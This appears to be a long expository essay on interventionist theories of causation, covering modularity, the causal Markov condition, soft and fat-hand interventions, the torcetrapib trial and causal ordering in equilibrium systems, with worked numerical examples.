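A more permissive account would let us set any variable in a model to any value and calculate the rest, whether or not the change is possible. The problem, according to Woodward, is that this would count the relation between the spins of two entangled particles as causal, which most physicists deny. A law relates the spins, but nobody can control one by acting on the other. Researchers have not settled which relations should count as causal. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022)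 finds growing support for a broader range of causes, but expresses doubt that anyone will find a rigorous definition and an easy recipe for choosing them.

A related problem arises when there are too many ways to make a change. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman stressed that questions such as whether obesity shortens life need well-defined interventions. People can lose weight by exercising or by taking up smoking, for example, and these have very different effects on lifespan. A health service that sets a target for average weight has therefore not yet specified an intervention.

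### Which interventions count?

If surviving some interventions is enough, the requirement may seem too easy to meet. Hitchcock and Woodward show how to construct a formula that passes by accident. A simple version is

$$h + (h - 10)(h - 20) = 4.9\,t^2.$$

The trick formula agrees with Galileo's rule for falls of exactly 10 and 20 metres, because the added product is zero at those distances. For a fall of 15 metres it makes $t^2$ negative, which is absurd. One suggested fix is to require a relation to hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual one. This rules out the trick formula but doesn't specify how wide the neighbourhood must be.

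Woodward doesn't think there is a single answer for every subject. A relation that survives every change another does, and more, is the more invariant of the two, but most pairs of relations can't be ranked this way. Researchers in each science also care about some changes more than others. Microeconomists want their principles to survive changes in prices and in what people know, but don't mind that brain surgery might disrupt them. These standards come from experience of which relations have held up. They suit a scientist choosing what to study, but a government planning something unusual may need a relation to survive a change that researchers in its advisers' field normally ignore.

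### Causes without regularities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that Woodward treats one test for causation as the meaning of the word. He replies that his account allows other kinds of evidence, including purely observational data, and applies to interventions that nobody can carry out. She also thinks causation has no single criterion. Woodward admits his account relies on just one, but says she has given no uncontroversial case where another criterion does better.

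Cartwright has also argued that regular behaviour usually depends on a stable arrangement of parts, such as the sun and its planets, and that causes can act where no such arrangement exists. For instance, a short circuit may cause a fire, though most short circuits do not. Woodward's account is compatible with this, because a claim about a single event needs no general rule connecting short circuits with fires. The claim that a short circuit caused a house fire one night requires only that the house would not have caught fire that night without it.

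Intervening on a cause may not change its effect if there is a backup. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group takes over whenever the first is inactive. Switching off the first group leaves the trait unchanged, even though that group was producing it. A geneticist can detect the first group's effect by keeping the second group inactive while varying the first.

Woodward's account can therefore accept causal claims that no stable generalisation supports, but such claims are of limited use to anyone who wants to act on them. Even if an investigator is right that a short circuit caused one fire, a landlord deciding which wiring to replace would still need to know how often similar faults start fires in other houses.

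## Can one mechanism be changed while the others stay the same?

To predict what a kerosene fire would do to the meat on the gas grill, we replaced the equation for the flame and kept the one for how meat cooks. That is legitimate only if the kerosene doesn't change how meat responds to a flame. *Modularity* is the general assumption that each mechanism in a system can change without changing the others. Evans and Shrapnel's *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation* takes its definition from a 1999 paper by Daniel Hausman and James Woodward. Under that definition, setting one variable from outside must not alter the equations for the others. The other variables may take new values, as the meat does, but they must still depend on their causes in the same way.

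Judea Pearl's general method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also replaces a single equation and assumes that the others stay the same. If the intervention had changed one of the others without anyone noticing, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

### Two systems that fit the same data

Suppose a grower records the water $X$ that each tomato plant receives, its leaf area $Y$ and the weight of its fruit $Z$, all as deviations from the average. (The numbers are invented.) The mechanisms are

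$$Y = 2X + U, \qquad Z = X + 3Y + V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ collect all other influences. They are independent of each other and of the water, and each has variance 1. Substituting the equation for $Y$ into the equation for $Z$ gives a second system:

$$Y = 2X + U, \qquad Z = 7X + 3U + V.$$

The two systems imply exactly the same observations, but they differ about what happens when the grower prunes.

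| What the grower does | Change in fruit, first system | Change in fruit, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a unit of water | +7 | +7 |
| Adds a unit of leaf area, same water | +3 | 0 |
| Adds a unit of water, prunes to keep leaf area fixed | +1 | +7 |

If the first system is the true one, pruning turns the 7 in the second system into a 1, although the grower touched only the leaves. A milder change, such as a new plant food that halves the effect of water on leaves, turns the 7 into a 4. The equation $Z = 7X + 3U + V$ is confluent in Haavelmo's sense. It contains the mechanism for leaves, so it stops holding when that mechanism changes. The original equation for fruit holds in every case.

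In the second system, the unexplained part of fruit weight is $3U + V$, which has a correlation of 0.95 with $U$, the unexplained part of leaf area. An analyst who assumes that separate mechanisms have unrelated disturbances would therefore prefer the first system. But this is an extra assumption, and philosophers have argued at length about whether it follows from modularity.

### Why expect mechanisms to be separable?

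One answer makes separability part of what a mechanism is. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, argues that if changing one supposed part always changes how another part behaves, the analyst has probably divided the system wrongly. He illustrates a correct division with a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down and friction holds it back, so its acceleration is

$$a = g\sin\theta - \mu g\cos\theta,$$

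where $\theta$ is the angle of the slope and $\mu$ measures the roughness of the surfaces. At 30 degrees with $\mu = 0.3$, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope so that $\mu$ falls to 0.1 raises this to 4.1 and leaves gravity as it was. On the moon the block would press less hard on the slope, but friction would still be 0.3 times that pressure, and the acceleration would be about 0.4. Nobody has to repeat the experiment to predict these results, because each change affects only one part of the formula.

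This answer could make modularity true by definition, since a defender can always blame a failure on a bad division. But whether a good division exists is still a question of fact. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) presents and criticises Hausman's reason for expecting one. Hausman argues that the complete cause of anything includes many helping conditions and the absence of many disturbances. Two effects may share their main cause, but they are unlikely to share all of these other factors. For example, water affects both the leaves and the fruit of a tomato plant, but caterpillars may eat only the leaves, so a grower could use caterpillars to change leaf area alone.

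Biologists have tested separability directly in the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes that digest lactose mostly when lactose is present. In the model of François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a regulatory gene produces a protein that blocks the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables that protein. If the parts are separable, breaking the regulatory gene should leave the enzyme genes working and permanently switched on. Bacteria with that defect make the enzymes at full levels, with or without lactose. If lactose instead switched on the enzyme genes directly, the defect should not have had this effect.

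In another experiment, the bacteria lacked working copies of both the regulatory gene and the gene for one of the enzymes. When researchers introduced DNA with working copies of both, the bacteria made the enzyme for a while and then stopped, presumably because the blocking protein had built up. The model predicts this too. Woodward doubts that psychologists can usually offer comparable evidence for the boxes in their diagrams of the mind.

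### From separate mechanisms to the causal Markov condition

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects must also accept the *causal Markov condition*. According to this condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, the variable's own value can help us predict only its effects. Once we know the air pressure, for instance, a barometer reading doesn't help us predict a storm. Most methods for inferring causes from observational data rely on this condition.

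Roughly, the argument is that once the pressure is fixed, the reading varies only because of influences peculiar to the instrument, such as a sticky needle. These influences act like random nudges to the needle. If the readings were still correlated with storms, nudging the needle would change the chance of a storm, and the reading would be a cause of storms. Since it isn't, the correlation must disappear.

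The argument must assume that the needle's stickiness is unrelated to storms, which the comparison with nudging obscures. Setting the needle by lottery cuts it off from the pressure and guarantees that its position is unrelated to the weather. A sticky needle still responds to the pressure, and there is no similar guarantee about its stickiness.

A second gap appears with more than two variables. Suppose three lights are each on half the time. Any two seem unrelated, but the third is on exactly when the other two differ. If no light affects another and they have no common cause, the causal Markov condition forbids this pattern, yet a test that compares two lights at a time cannot detect the violation. A stronger definition of modularity can close both gaps, but it is doubtful that the repaired argument still explains why the condition should hold, because the stronger premise already includes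 much of the independence that the argument was meant to derive.

Cartwright thinks the condition is often false, for example when a cause acts probabilistically and makes a product and a by-product together. Suppose a chemical process makes the desired chemical on 80% of its runs and releases a pollutant on exactly those runs. Even given that the process ran, the chemical and the pollutant are not independent, because they appear together 80% of the time and independence would require 64%.

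Cartwright criticised Hausman and Woodward's argument for the causal Markov condition in 2002. They replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), where they conceded that she had exposed gaps and difficulties, rebuilt their central argument, and disputed that the condition fails as widely as she claims. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argue that violations would also upset a widely shared expectation that unconnected things do not become correlated spontaneously. Most people told about the chemical process would probably look for a hidden event, such as the start of the reaction, that explains both outputs. That is good evidence about how people reason, but if chance decides the outcome and there is no hidden event, the expectation is wrong for that process.

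Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still rejected the proof, partly because she thought it starts from the wrong premise. The proof needs the principle that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. The belief that causes are useful for manipulating their effects is instead a belief that a relation passes such a test if it is causal, and a person could accept that without accepting the principle.

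Pearl does not need such a proof because he assumes more. Evans and Shrapnel explain that he assumes both that the unmodelled disturbances are uncorrelated and that each mechanism can be replaced separately. Together, these assumptions guarantee the condition. The tomato grower who uses Pearl's method has therefore assumed that the disturbances are independent, not derived this from the separability of leaves and fruit.

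### Cartwright's machines

Cartwright's objection to modularity starts with the example of a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever. The lever raises the rack and also breaks the circuit. One version of modularity requires a cause that could move the rack and nothing else. Cartwright argues that the toaster's design allows no such cause, because the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it.

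In Cartwright's view, a defender who counted the bolt as a separate cause of the rack's movement would be confusing the causes at work inside a toaster with the reasons why a toaster of that design works as it does. The bolt is also a poor experimental variable. It is always in place in toasters that match the design. It is sometimes missing among all the toasters from one factory, but workers careless enough to forget bolts may also misplace sensors, so the faults would not be independent.

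She also describes a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing them all. If modularity were universal, either such a device would be impossible or nothing inside it would cause anything. Neither is believable, and the same argument applies to a bomb that nobody can defuse.

Her carburettor is a harder case because its mechanisms share a chamber, not just a bolt. Air speeds up through a narrow throat, and the low pressure there draws petrol out of a nozzle. Cartwright's *Causation* gives separate equations for the airflow, the pressure, the petrol leaving the tube and the petrol in the chamber, but the coefficients in all of them depend partly on the chamber's shape. Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit in which each connection has its own physical mechanism. Cartwright replies that this would waste space and material in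 a carburettor, whose designers deliberately make one shape do several jobs.

An engineer who widens the throat to get more petrol might therefore not get it. If the engine draws the same volume of air each second through twice the area, the air moves at half the speed, and the pressure drop that sucks in the petrol shrinks to roughly a quarter. A calculation that changed only the equation for how much can pass through would miss this.

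The engineer could instead include the throat's width in the equations as a variable. Widening the throat would then change one variable with several effects and leave every equation intact. This is good practice and formally restores modularity, but the engineer has to know how each coefficient depends on the width. The old equations do not contain that information, because their coefficients were estimated at the old width.

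Other changes to the same carburettor affect only one mechanism. If a separate pump injects petrol into the chamber, the chamber keeps its shape, and the equations for airflow and pressure should still hold. Similarly, a repairer can take out the toaster's bolt and lift the rack by hand without affecting the sensor or the magnet. Cartwright could say that this is no longer the same toaster, but that hardly matters to the repairer. Evans and Shrapnel call modularity a relative notion, because it holds over some range of interventions and background conditions. Cartwright's machines show that modularity can fail when a machine is redesigned, and the sealed device shows that it can fail for every change someone is able to make. Neither example shows that it fails for every change to an ordinary machine.

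### Can people do without it?

Pearl has defended modularity because questions about what would have happened are otherwise ambiguous. For example, whether the toaster's circuit would still have broken if the rack had not risen depends on why the rack stayed down. The circuit would not have broken if the lever had jammed, but it would have if the bolt had fallen out. Pearl's rule is to change only the mechanism for the rack, which gives the answer that the circuit would still have broken. Cartwright accepts that the rule is useful, but any rule that always gave an answer would remove the ambiguity, and people ask such questions for different purposes. Someone trying to find out why a toaster's rack has stuck may want to know about the lever.

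She also denies that testing or using a cause requires being able to change it separately from other causes. Drug trials cannot give people a pill without also giving them hope, so researchers give the control group a dummy pill and compare the groups. They need to know the size of the other effect, but it doesn't have to be zero, although zero is most convenient.

Still, she does not want to abandon modularity. In 2001 she stated theorems showing that, in linear systems where each effect has an independent cause of its own, varying those causes one at a time correctly shows whether a causal claim is true. She thinks Pearl's question about the effect of an intervention is sensible in such systems, where it has a clear answer. She objects to treating the systems that suit the method as the only ones with causes.

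Woodward has moved some way towards her view on biology. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, he still gives modularity an important role in explanations by mechanism, but he agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems may not suit such explanations. For someone who wants to act on a system, the remaining disagreement about the meaning of "cause" matters less than whether the planned change will also disturb the mechanisms that lead to the target.

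### Independent mechanisms in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have adopted a related assumption, the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. The principle is that changing one mechanism does not change the others (modularity) and that knowing one gives no information about the others.

In 2012 Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues derived a testable prediction from the claim about information. Suppose a program learns to predict labels from inputs, using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If the inputs cause the labels, the distribution of the inputs should contain no information about how the labels depend on them, so the unlabelled examples should not help. If the labels cause the inputs, the unlabelled examples may help. For example, a person who writes a 7 first decides on the number and then draws it, so unlabelled images of handwriting could show which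 shapes belong together. Published benchmark results broadly agreed with the prediction. That supports the claim about information but provides little evidence about modularity, because two mechanisms could look unrelated in one dataset and still change together when someone redesigns the system.

In 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues set out the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which is that a change in conditions usually alters only a few causal mechanisms. In the school example, this could help an analyst find the direction of causation. The analyst can describe the data as a distribution of teaching hours plus a rule for how understanding depends on hours, or as a distribution of understanding plus a rule for how hours depend on understanding.

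| | Variance of hours | Slope of understanding on hours | Variance of understanding | Slope of hours on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Schools set their own timetables | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4/5 |
| Timetables and teaching methods both change | 3/2 | 4/3 | 4 | 1/2 |

When schools set their own timetables, only the variance of hours changes in the causal description, while both parts of the reverse description change. An analyst who prefers the description with fewer changes will correctly conclude that hours affect understanding.

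The last row describes a broader reform. Hours become a little more variable, each hour teaches more, and the variance of the other influences on understanding rises from 1 to 4/3. Both parts of the causal description change, but in the reverse description only the distribution of understanding changes. The slope of hours on understanding is still 1/2, and the scatter around it is unchanged. The same analyst would conclude that understanding determines hours. Getting exactly these numbers would be an unlikely coincidence, but reforms commonly change several mechanisms at once, and this is almost unavoidable when redesigning a carburettor.

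## What if an action changes more than its intended variable?

Suppose a school offers after-hours tutoring, and motivated pupils choose more of it than others. In *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) use a similar case to show that a policy can be more complicated than fixing a variable at one value. The school could change the hours of tutoring in several ways, and each leaves different relationships intact.

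| Kind of action | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the value | Every pupil gets two hours a week | Every mechanism except the one for hours |
| Sets it by a rule or a lottery | Only pupils with low earlier grades get tutoring | Every mechanism except the one for hours |
| Shifts it | Every pupil gets one hour more than they chose | All other mechanisms, and the difference in hours between motivated and unmotivated pupils |
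| Changes how it depends on its causes | A free bus home halves the effect of motivation on hours | All other mechanisms; motivated pupils still get more hours |
| Acts on unknown variables | A "study support scheme" that nobody documented | Only what the data show the scheme left alone |
| Fat hand | Tutors also coach pupils for the exam | Mechanisms other than those for hours and exam scores |

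In the first four rows, an hour of tutoring still has the same effect on a pupil as before. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) treats fixing a value as a special case of a soft intervention, in which the new mechanism does not depend on any of the variable's causes and has no randomness.

A *fat-hand* intervention changes other variables or mechanisms besides the intended one, like a hand too big to press a single key. For example, editing a training text to make it longer usually changes its content too. A more careful action can sometimes avoid the problem, but in some systems, such as the carburettor, nothing more precise is possible.

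### What soft interventions preserve

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, compare soft interventions, such as the income supplement, with interventions that cut a variable off from its causes, such as assigning incomes by lottery. Researchers often have to settle for the soft kind, because a lottery would be very expensive and assigning some people too little to live on would be unethical. It may be impossible to cut some variables off completely. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can give a person a belief that is independent of their earlier beliefs.

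If a lottery set people's incomes, any remaining correlation between income and health would not come from a common cause such as family background. A supplement only adds to existing incomes, so some of the correlation might still come from such a cause. Researchers therefore have to compare people who received the supplement with people who did not, instead of comparing rich with poor.

Soft interventions have an advantage when researchers don't know which variables affect which. Supplementing people's incomes preserves the evidence of what normally determines them, while assigning incomes by lottery destroys it. With eight variables and no hidden common causes, researchers who intervene on one variable at a time may need seven experiments, whether the interventions are soft or cut the variable off from its causes. If they can intervene on many variables at once, they may still need four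 experiments with interventions of the second kind, but only one with soft interventions. That single experiment needs more data, though, and it can fail if there are hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines assume that each intervention acts directly on only one variable, and they warn that their results do not hold in general for fat hands.

### Predicting the effect of a new policy

Correa and Bareinboim developed *σ-calculus*, a set of rules for predicting the effects of soft interventions from existing data. They wanted to study realistic policies, such as one that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%, because no government could eliminate cigarettes.

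In the tutoring example, let half of the pupils have low earlier grades. At present 10% of them take tutoring, compared with 50% of pupils with high grades. The table gives the share of each group who pass the exam. (The numbers are invented.)

| Earlier grades | Pass without tutoring | Pass with tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 60% |
| High | 80% | 90% |

Overall, 85% of tutored pupils pass, compared with 54% of the others. The school then tutors every pupil with low grades and nobody else. Now 60% of tutored pupils pass, compared with 80% of the others. The relationship between tutoring and passing has reversed, so tutoring appears to have become harmful. But tutoring works exactly as it did before, and the overall pass rate has risen from 63.5% to 70%.

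The second rule of σ-calculus identifies which relationships an analyst can carry over. Let $x$ stand for whether a pupil has tutoring, $w$ for earlier grades, $y$ for the exam result and $\sigma_X$ for the new policy. The rule permits the step

$$P(y \mid x, w;\, \sigma_X) = P(y \mid x, w)$$

if, once we know a pupil's earlier grades, nothing connects tutoring with the result except the effect of tutoring itself. To check this, the analyst draws the causal diagram, erases the arrows leading out of tutoring, and looks for any remaining connection. If motivation affects results only through tutoring, no connection remains, and the old pass rates apply to the new policy. Tutoring cannot change last year's grades either, so

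$$P(y;\, \sigma_X) = \sum_{x,w} P(y \mid x, w)\,P^*(x \mid w)\,P(w),$$

where $P^*$ is the school's new rule for assigning tutoring. The predicted pass rate is half of 60% plus half of 80%, which is 70%.

The condition has to hold under both the old policy and the new one. Suppose an analyst knows how motivated pupils are but not their earlier grades. Under the old policy, tutoring depends only on motivation, so the condition holds among equally motivated pupils. Under the new policy, tutoring depends on earlier grades, which also affect the result, so the condition fails. Correa and Bareinboim point out that the conclusion of a well-known 1995 example is wrong because it doesn't account for this requirement.

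The calculus requires the analyst to know which mechanisms the policy replaces. If the tutors also start coaching pupils for the exam, the 60% in the table will change, and the predicted 70% will be wrong.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

An action can have an unpredictable effect even if it changes only the intended variable. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes hypothetical researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

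Treat total cholesterol as the sum of the two, and let

$$\text{risk} = 2 \cdot \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}.$$

Raising total cholesterol by 10 raises the risk by 20 if the whole increase is LDL, lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL, and leaves it unchanged if a third is LDL and the rest is HDL. "The effect of total cholesterol" therefore has no single value, although a regression would still produce one. If LDL and HDL vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1, the slope of risk on total cholesterol is 1.4. The slope could stay at 1.4 in sample after sample without predicting what any particular diet will do.

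In Spirtes and Scheines's version, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and a person with one low and one high has a medium total. At that total, the probability of heart disease is 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. A randomised trial of a drug that brings people to a medium total would give a single answer, say 10%, and would not show that another drug could produce the same total with an 80% probability of disease. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more informative to report the whole range, and think that even "can't tell" would be a less misleading answer.

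Even researchers who had never heard of HDL could find a clue in the example's figures that the risk of heart disease depends on more than total cholesterol. High HDL also causes a second disease. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36% of those with the second disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, the two shares would be equal, and it would not matter how a drug changed the total.

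Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, observes that the ambiguity disappears if we define an intervention as a complete physical change to the system, but concedes that this is impractical in most sciences. A researcher can still remove some of the ambiguity by naming the drug and the dose instead of the cholesterol level.

### The torcetrapib trial

That example assumes that HDL protects against heart disease. People with high HDL do tend to have less heart disease, and drug companies hoped to prevent the disease by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the first large trial of such a drug, Pfizer's torcetrapib.

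The trial, called ILLUMINATE, randomly assigned 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes to take atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, either alone or with torcetrapib. The organisers planned to follow them for about four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib.

Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as its designers intended. HDL cholesterol rose by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, and LDL fell by 20% or more, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. But *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients on the drug had 25% more cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths, and that their systolic blood pressure was 5.4 mmHg higher. The absolute increases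 were 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*.

Randomisation makes it very likely that torcetrapib caused the extra deaths. But the researchers assigned the drug at random, and not the level of HDL. Roughly,

$$\text{change in risk} = a\,\Delta\text{HDL} + b\,\Delta\text{LDL} + s,$$

where $\Delta$ means the change in each kind of cholesterol and $s$ is everything else the drug does. The trial measured the change in risk and both changes in cholesterol. Even if we know $b$ from other drugs that lower LDL, one equation cannot determine both $a$ and $s$. Perhaps raising HDL does nothing and the drug is mildly poisonous, or perhaps raising HDL helps and the drug is very poisonous. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe torcetrapib doesn't need to know which, but a company designing another drug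 to raise HDL does. The investigators themselves, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), suggested both a rise in the hormone aldosterone and harm from blocking CETP itself as possible explanations.

### A fat hand, a poor lever or both?

Experiments on rats gave good evidence of a fat hand. Rats do not make CETP, but torcetrapib still raised their blood pressure, so it can't have done so by blocking CETP. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* reports this but doubts that side effects explain the whole failure. It argues that they would have had to cancel an expected 25% reduction in deaths from lower LDL and a 75% reduction from higher HDL, and then add the observed 25% increase. The review adds these percentages to get 125%, but if the effects multiply, as relative risks usually do, the side effects would have had to raise the risk more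 than sixfold. That is a good reason to doubt that raising HDL reduces deaths so much, but a smaller benefit from HDL and a smaller harm from the drug could also have produced the result.

Genetic studies suggest that blocking CETP is not what harmed the patients. Some people inherit variants that make CETP less active, and *Unravelling HDL* cites several studies in which they had less cardiovascular disease. Brody and colleagues add that genetic analyses of CETP alone have not reproduced any of torcetrapib's harms. But the variants both raise HDL and lower LDL, so the studies don't show which change helps.

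A later CETP blocker, dalcetrapib, came closer to changing only HDL. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that it raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. It also did not raise blood pressure. So torcetrapib was probably a fat hand, and HDL is probably also a poor target, at least when a drug raises it by blocking CETP.

That last qualification matters because HDL may be ambiguous, as total cholesterol is. The tests measure how much cholesterol the HDL particles carry, not how well the particles work. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* mentions the possibility that torcetrapib produced HDL particles that were defective or even harmful. If so, a drug that raised HDL in another way might have a different effect.

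### Comparing different ways of moving the same variable

If an action works only through its intended variable, any other action that moves the variable by the same amount should have the same effect. Torcetrapib and dalcetrapib both raised HDL, but only torcetrapib increased deaths. The difference in how much they raised HDL is unlikely to explain this unless HDL itself is harmful. Such different results suggest that at least one of the actions also affects the outcome by another route, or that the variable is ambiguous, but they do not show which action is responsible.

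Agreement between actions is convincing only if they do not share a side effect. Another CETP blocker, anacetrapib, raised HDL by 138% in a trial with 1,623 patients and showed none of torcetrapib's side effects, but it lowered LDL by 40%. If both anacetrapib and the genetic variants prevent heart attacks, lower LDL could be the reason in both cases.

The comparison also assumes that the actions work on similar people over similar periods. Inherited variants act from conception, whereas most patients in ILLUMINATE took torcetrapib for less than two years. A drug could fail where a variant succeeds simply because patients started it too late.

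### Checking outcomes that should not change

Researchers can also check an outcome that the intended variable should not affect. If a lottery gives some schools extra mathematics lessons and their pupils also get better at history, the programme may have made them work harder in general. This check relies on the assumption that mathematics lessons don't help with history.

*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial with 900 patients in which the drug torcetrapib had the unintended effect of raising systolic blood pressure by 2.8 mmHg, far more than chance would explain. Detecting an increase in deaths takes many more patients, so a change in blood pressure can give an early warning, although it does not show how much of the later harm is caused by the rise in pressure.

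Finding no side effects is less informative, because the action may have changed something nobody measured. Researchers who check dozens of outcomes will also find a few that changed by chance. The rat experiments avoided some of these problems by removing the intended route, but they relied on torcetrapib having the same side effects in rats as in people.

### Working out what the action touched

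A third approach is to estimate from data which mechanisms an action changed. Suppose a new programme raises average teaching hours by 1, understanding by 1 and test scores by 4. Under the equations for these variables, the extra hour accounts for the gain in understanding, but that gain accounts for only 1 point of the gain in scores. The programme must therefore also act on scores directly, perhaps through coaching. If nobody had measured understanding, an analyst could still see that scores rose by 3 points more than the extra hour explains, but couldn't tell whether coaching or better teaching was the cause.

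Eaton and Murphy (2007) automated this kind of reasoning in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*. They add each intervention to the causal diagram as an extra variable and calculate the probability of each arrow from it, while also working out how the ordinary variables affect one another. In simulations with five variables, the method found the right structure without information about the targets, but the same amount of data left more uncertainty than when the targets were given.

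Eaton and Murphy then applied their method to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some of which had been treated with one of six chemicals, each designed to activate or inhibit one protein. The method found the intended target of five of the six, but each chemical also seemed to affect several other proteins, typically close neighbours of the target. Eaton and Murphy think this is biologically plausible, since some of the chemicals work by altering substances that nobody measured. But the method assumes there are no hidden variables, so a chemical that changes one hidden substance can look like a "fat hand" intervention, which directly affects several proteins. The method also assumes that nothing in the cells influences which chemical they receive, which the experimenters could ensure.

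Brody and colleagues looked for torcetrapib's other targets in a similar way. An earlier study of ILLUMINATE patients had measured 1,129 proteins in their blood and found that 200 changed after three months on the drug. Brody's team excluded proteins whose changes could be explained by changes in blood fats, then studied 95 of the rest using *Mendelian randomisation*. This method relies on the fact that people inherit genetic variants largely at random. If people who inherit variants that raise the level of a protein also have higher blood pressure, the protein may be a cause.

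The method requires that the variant affects the protein, that nothing else connects the variant with the outcome, and that the variant affects the outcome only through the protein. The last condition means that the variant is not a fat hand. Brody and colleagues tried statistical methods that relax this condition in different ways, and their conclusions changed little.

They found six proteins that affected blood pressure. Torcetrapib changed four of them in the direction that should raise blood pressure, which did rise in the trial, and the other two in the direction that should lower it. Six coin tosses would produce at least four heads about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the method can predict the direction of a side effect. The result for one of the four, PDE5A, is also puzzling, because the genetic evidence implies that lower levels of the protein raise blood pressure,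 but sildenafil, which inhibits the protein, lowers blood pressure. Brody and colleagues found that the direction of the genetic association varied with the tissue, and with whether the variants were linked to levels of the protein or to the gene's activity.

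## Do causal relations survive intervention in systems that settle into equilibrium?

Many systems reach equilibrium before anyone measures them. A bath with the tap running and the drain open fills until water leaves as fast as it enters, and then the depth stays the same. Some of the relations an analyst finds in such a system hold only because it has reached equilibrium. Even a surgical intervention can break these relations if it stops the system from settling as before.

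### Reading causes from the order of solution

Simultaneous equations like Haavelmo's don't specify which variable each equation determines. In 1953 Herbert Simon proposed a way to work this out. His method solves the smallest set of equations that has as many unknowns as equations, puts the answers into the remaining equations, and repeats. When an equation yields a new variable, the already known variables in that equation are its causes.

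Iwasaki (1988) applied the method to a bath, an example that she and Simon used again in 1994. Let $K$ measure how far the drain is open, and choose units that keep the numbers simple. Once the bath has settled,

$$Q_{\text{in}} = 6, \quad K = 2, \quad Q_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{in}}, \quad Q_{\text{out}} = KP, \quad P = D,$$

where $P$ is the pressure at the drain and $D$ is the depth. The inflow and the drain setting each have an equation to themselves, so they come first. The balance between inflow and outflow then gives an outflow of 6. With the outflow and $K$ known, the fourth equation gives a pressure of 3, and the last gives a depth of 3. So inflow causes outflow, outflow and the drain setting cause pressure, and pressure causes depth.

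Sometimes the smallest solvable set contains several equations. In the market with a tax, for example, one has to solve demand and supply together. The method then puts income and the tax before price and quantity, but it doesn't order price and quantity relative to each other.

Iwasaki defends the result for the bath as correct for the values at which the bath comes to rest, although it seems to reverse the usual account, in which depth causes pressure and pressure drives water out. If someone opens the drain to $K = 3$, outflow jumps to 9, which is more than the tap supplies, so the depth falls. Pressure and outflow fall with it until outflow is back at 6 and the depth is 2. Opening the drain therefore lowers the resting depth and pressure but leaves the resting outflow unchanged. If pressure determined the resting outflow, a lower pressure at the same drain setting would mean a lower outflow,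 but the bath cannot rest until outflow equals inflow.

### Holding the depth

Suppose someone holds the depth at 5 by topping up the bath from a jug. The pressure rises to 5, and with $K = 2$ the outflow becomes 10, of which the tap supplies 6 and the jug 4. But in Simon's ordering depth is the last effect and causes nothing, so holding it should leave the pressure at 3.

The jug is not a fat hand, even though it adds to the inflow, because the extra water affects the pressure and the outflow only by raising the depth, as a surgical intervention on depth should. The prediction fails because the ordering came from the equation $Q_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{in}}$, which held because the depth was free to move until the two flows matched. Holding the depth fixed removes that freedom, so the equation no longer has to hold.

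Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, turned this into a general question. An analyst can let the system settle, write down the resulting causal model and then intervene in the model. Or the analyst can intervene in a model of how the system changes over time and then let that settle. Dash proved that the two need not agree, and returned to the subject in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). For the bath, the model over time replaces the balance equation with

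$$\frac{dD}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}.$$

Holding the depth at 5 in this model gives the correct pressure and outflow. Analysts who build a causal model from equilibrium data use the other route.

### When the two routes disagree

Whether they agree depends on how the variable regulates itself. Following Iwasaki and Simon, Dash calls a variable *self-regulating* if its rate of change depends directly on its own value, and proves that the order makes no difference for such variables. The temperature of a cup of tea is an example, because the tea cools faster the hotter it is.

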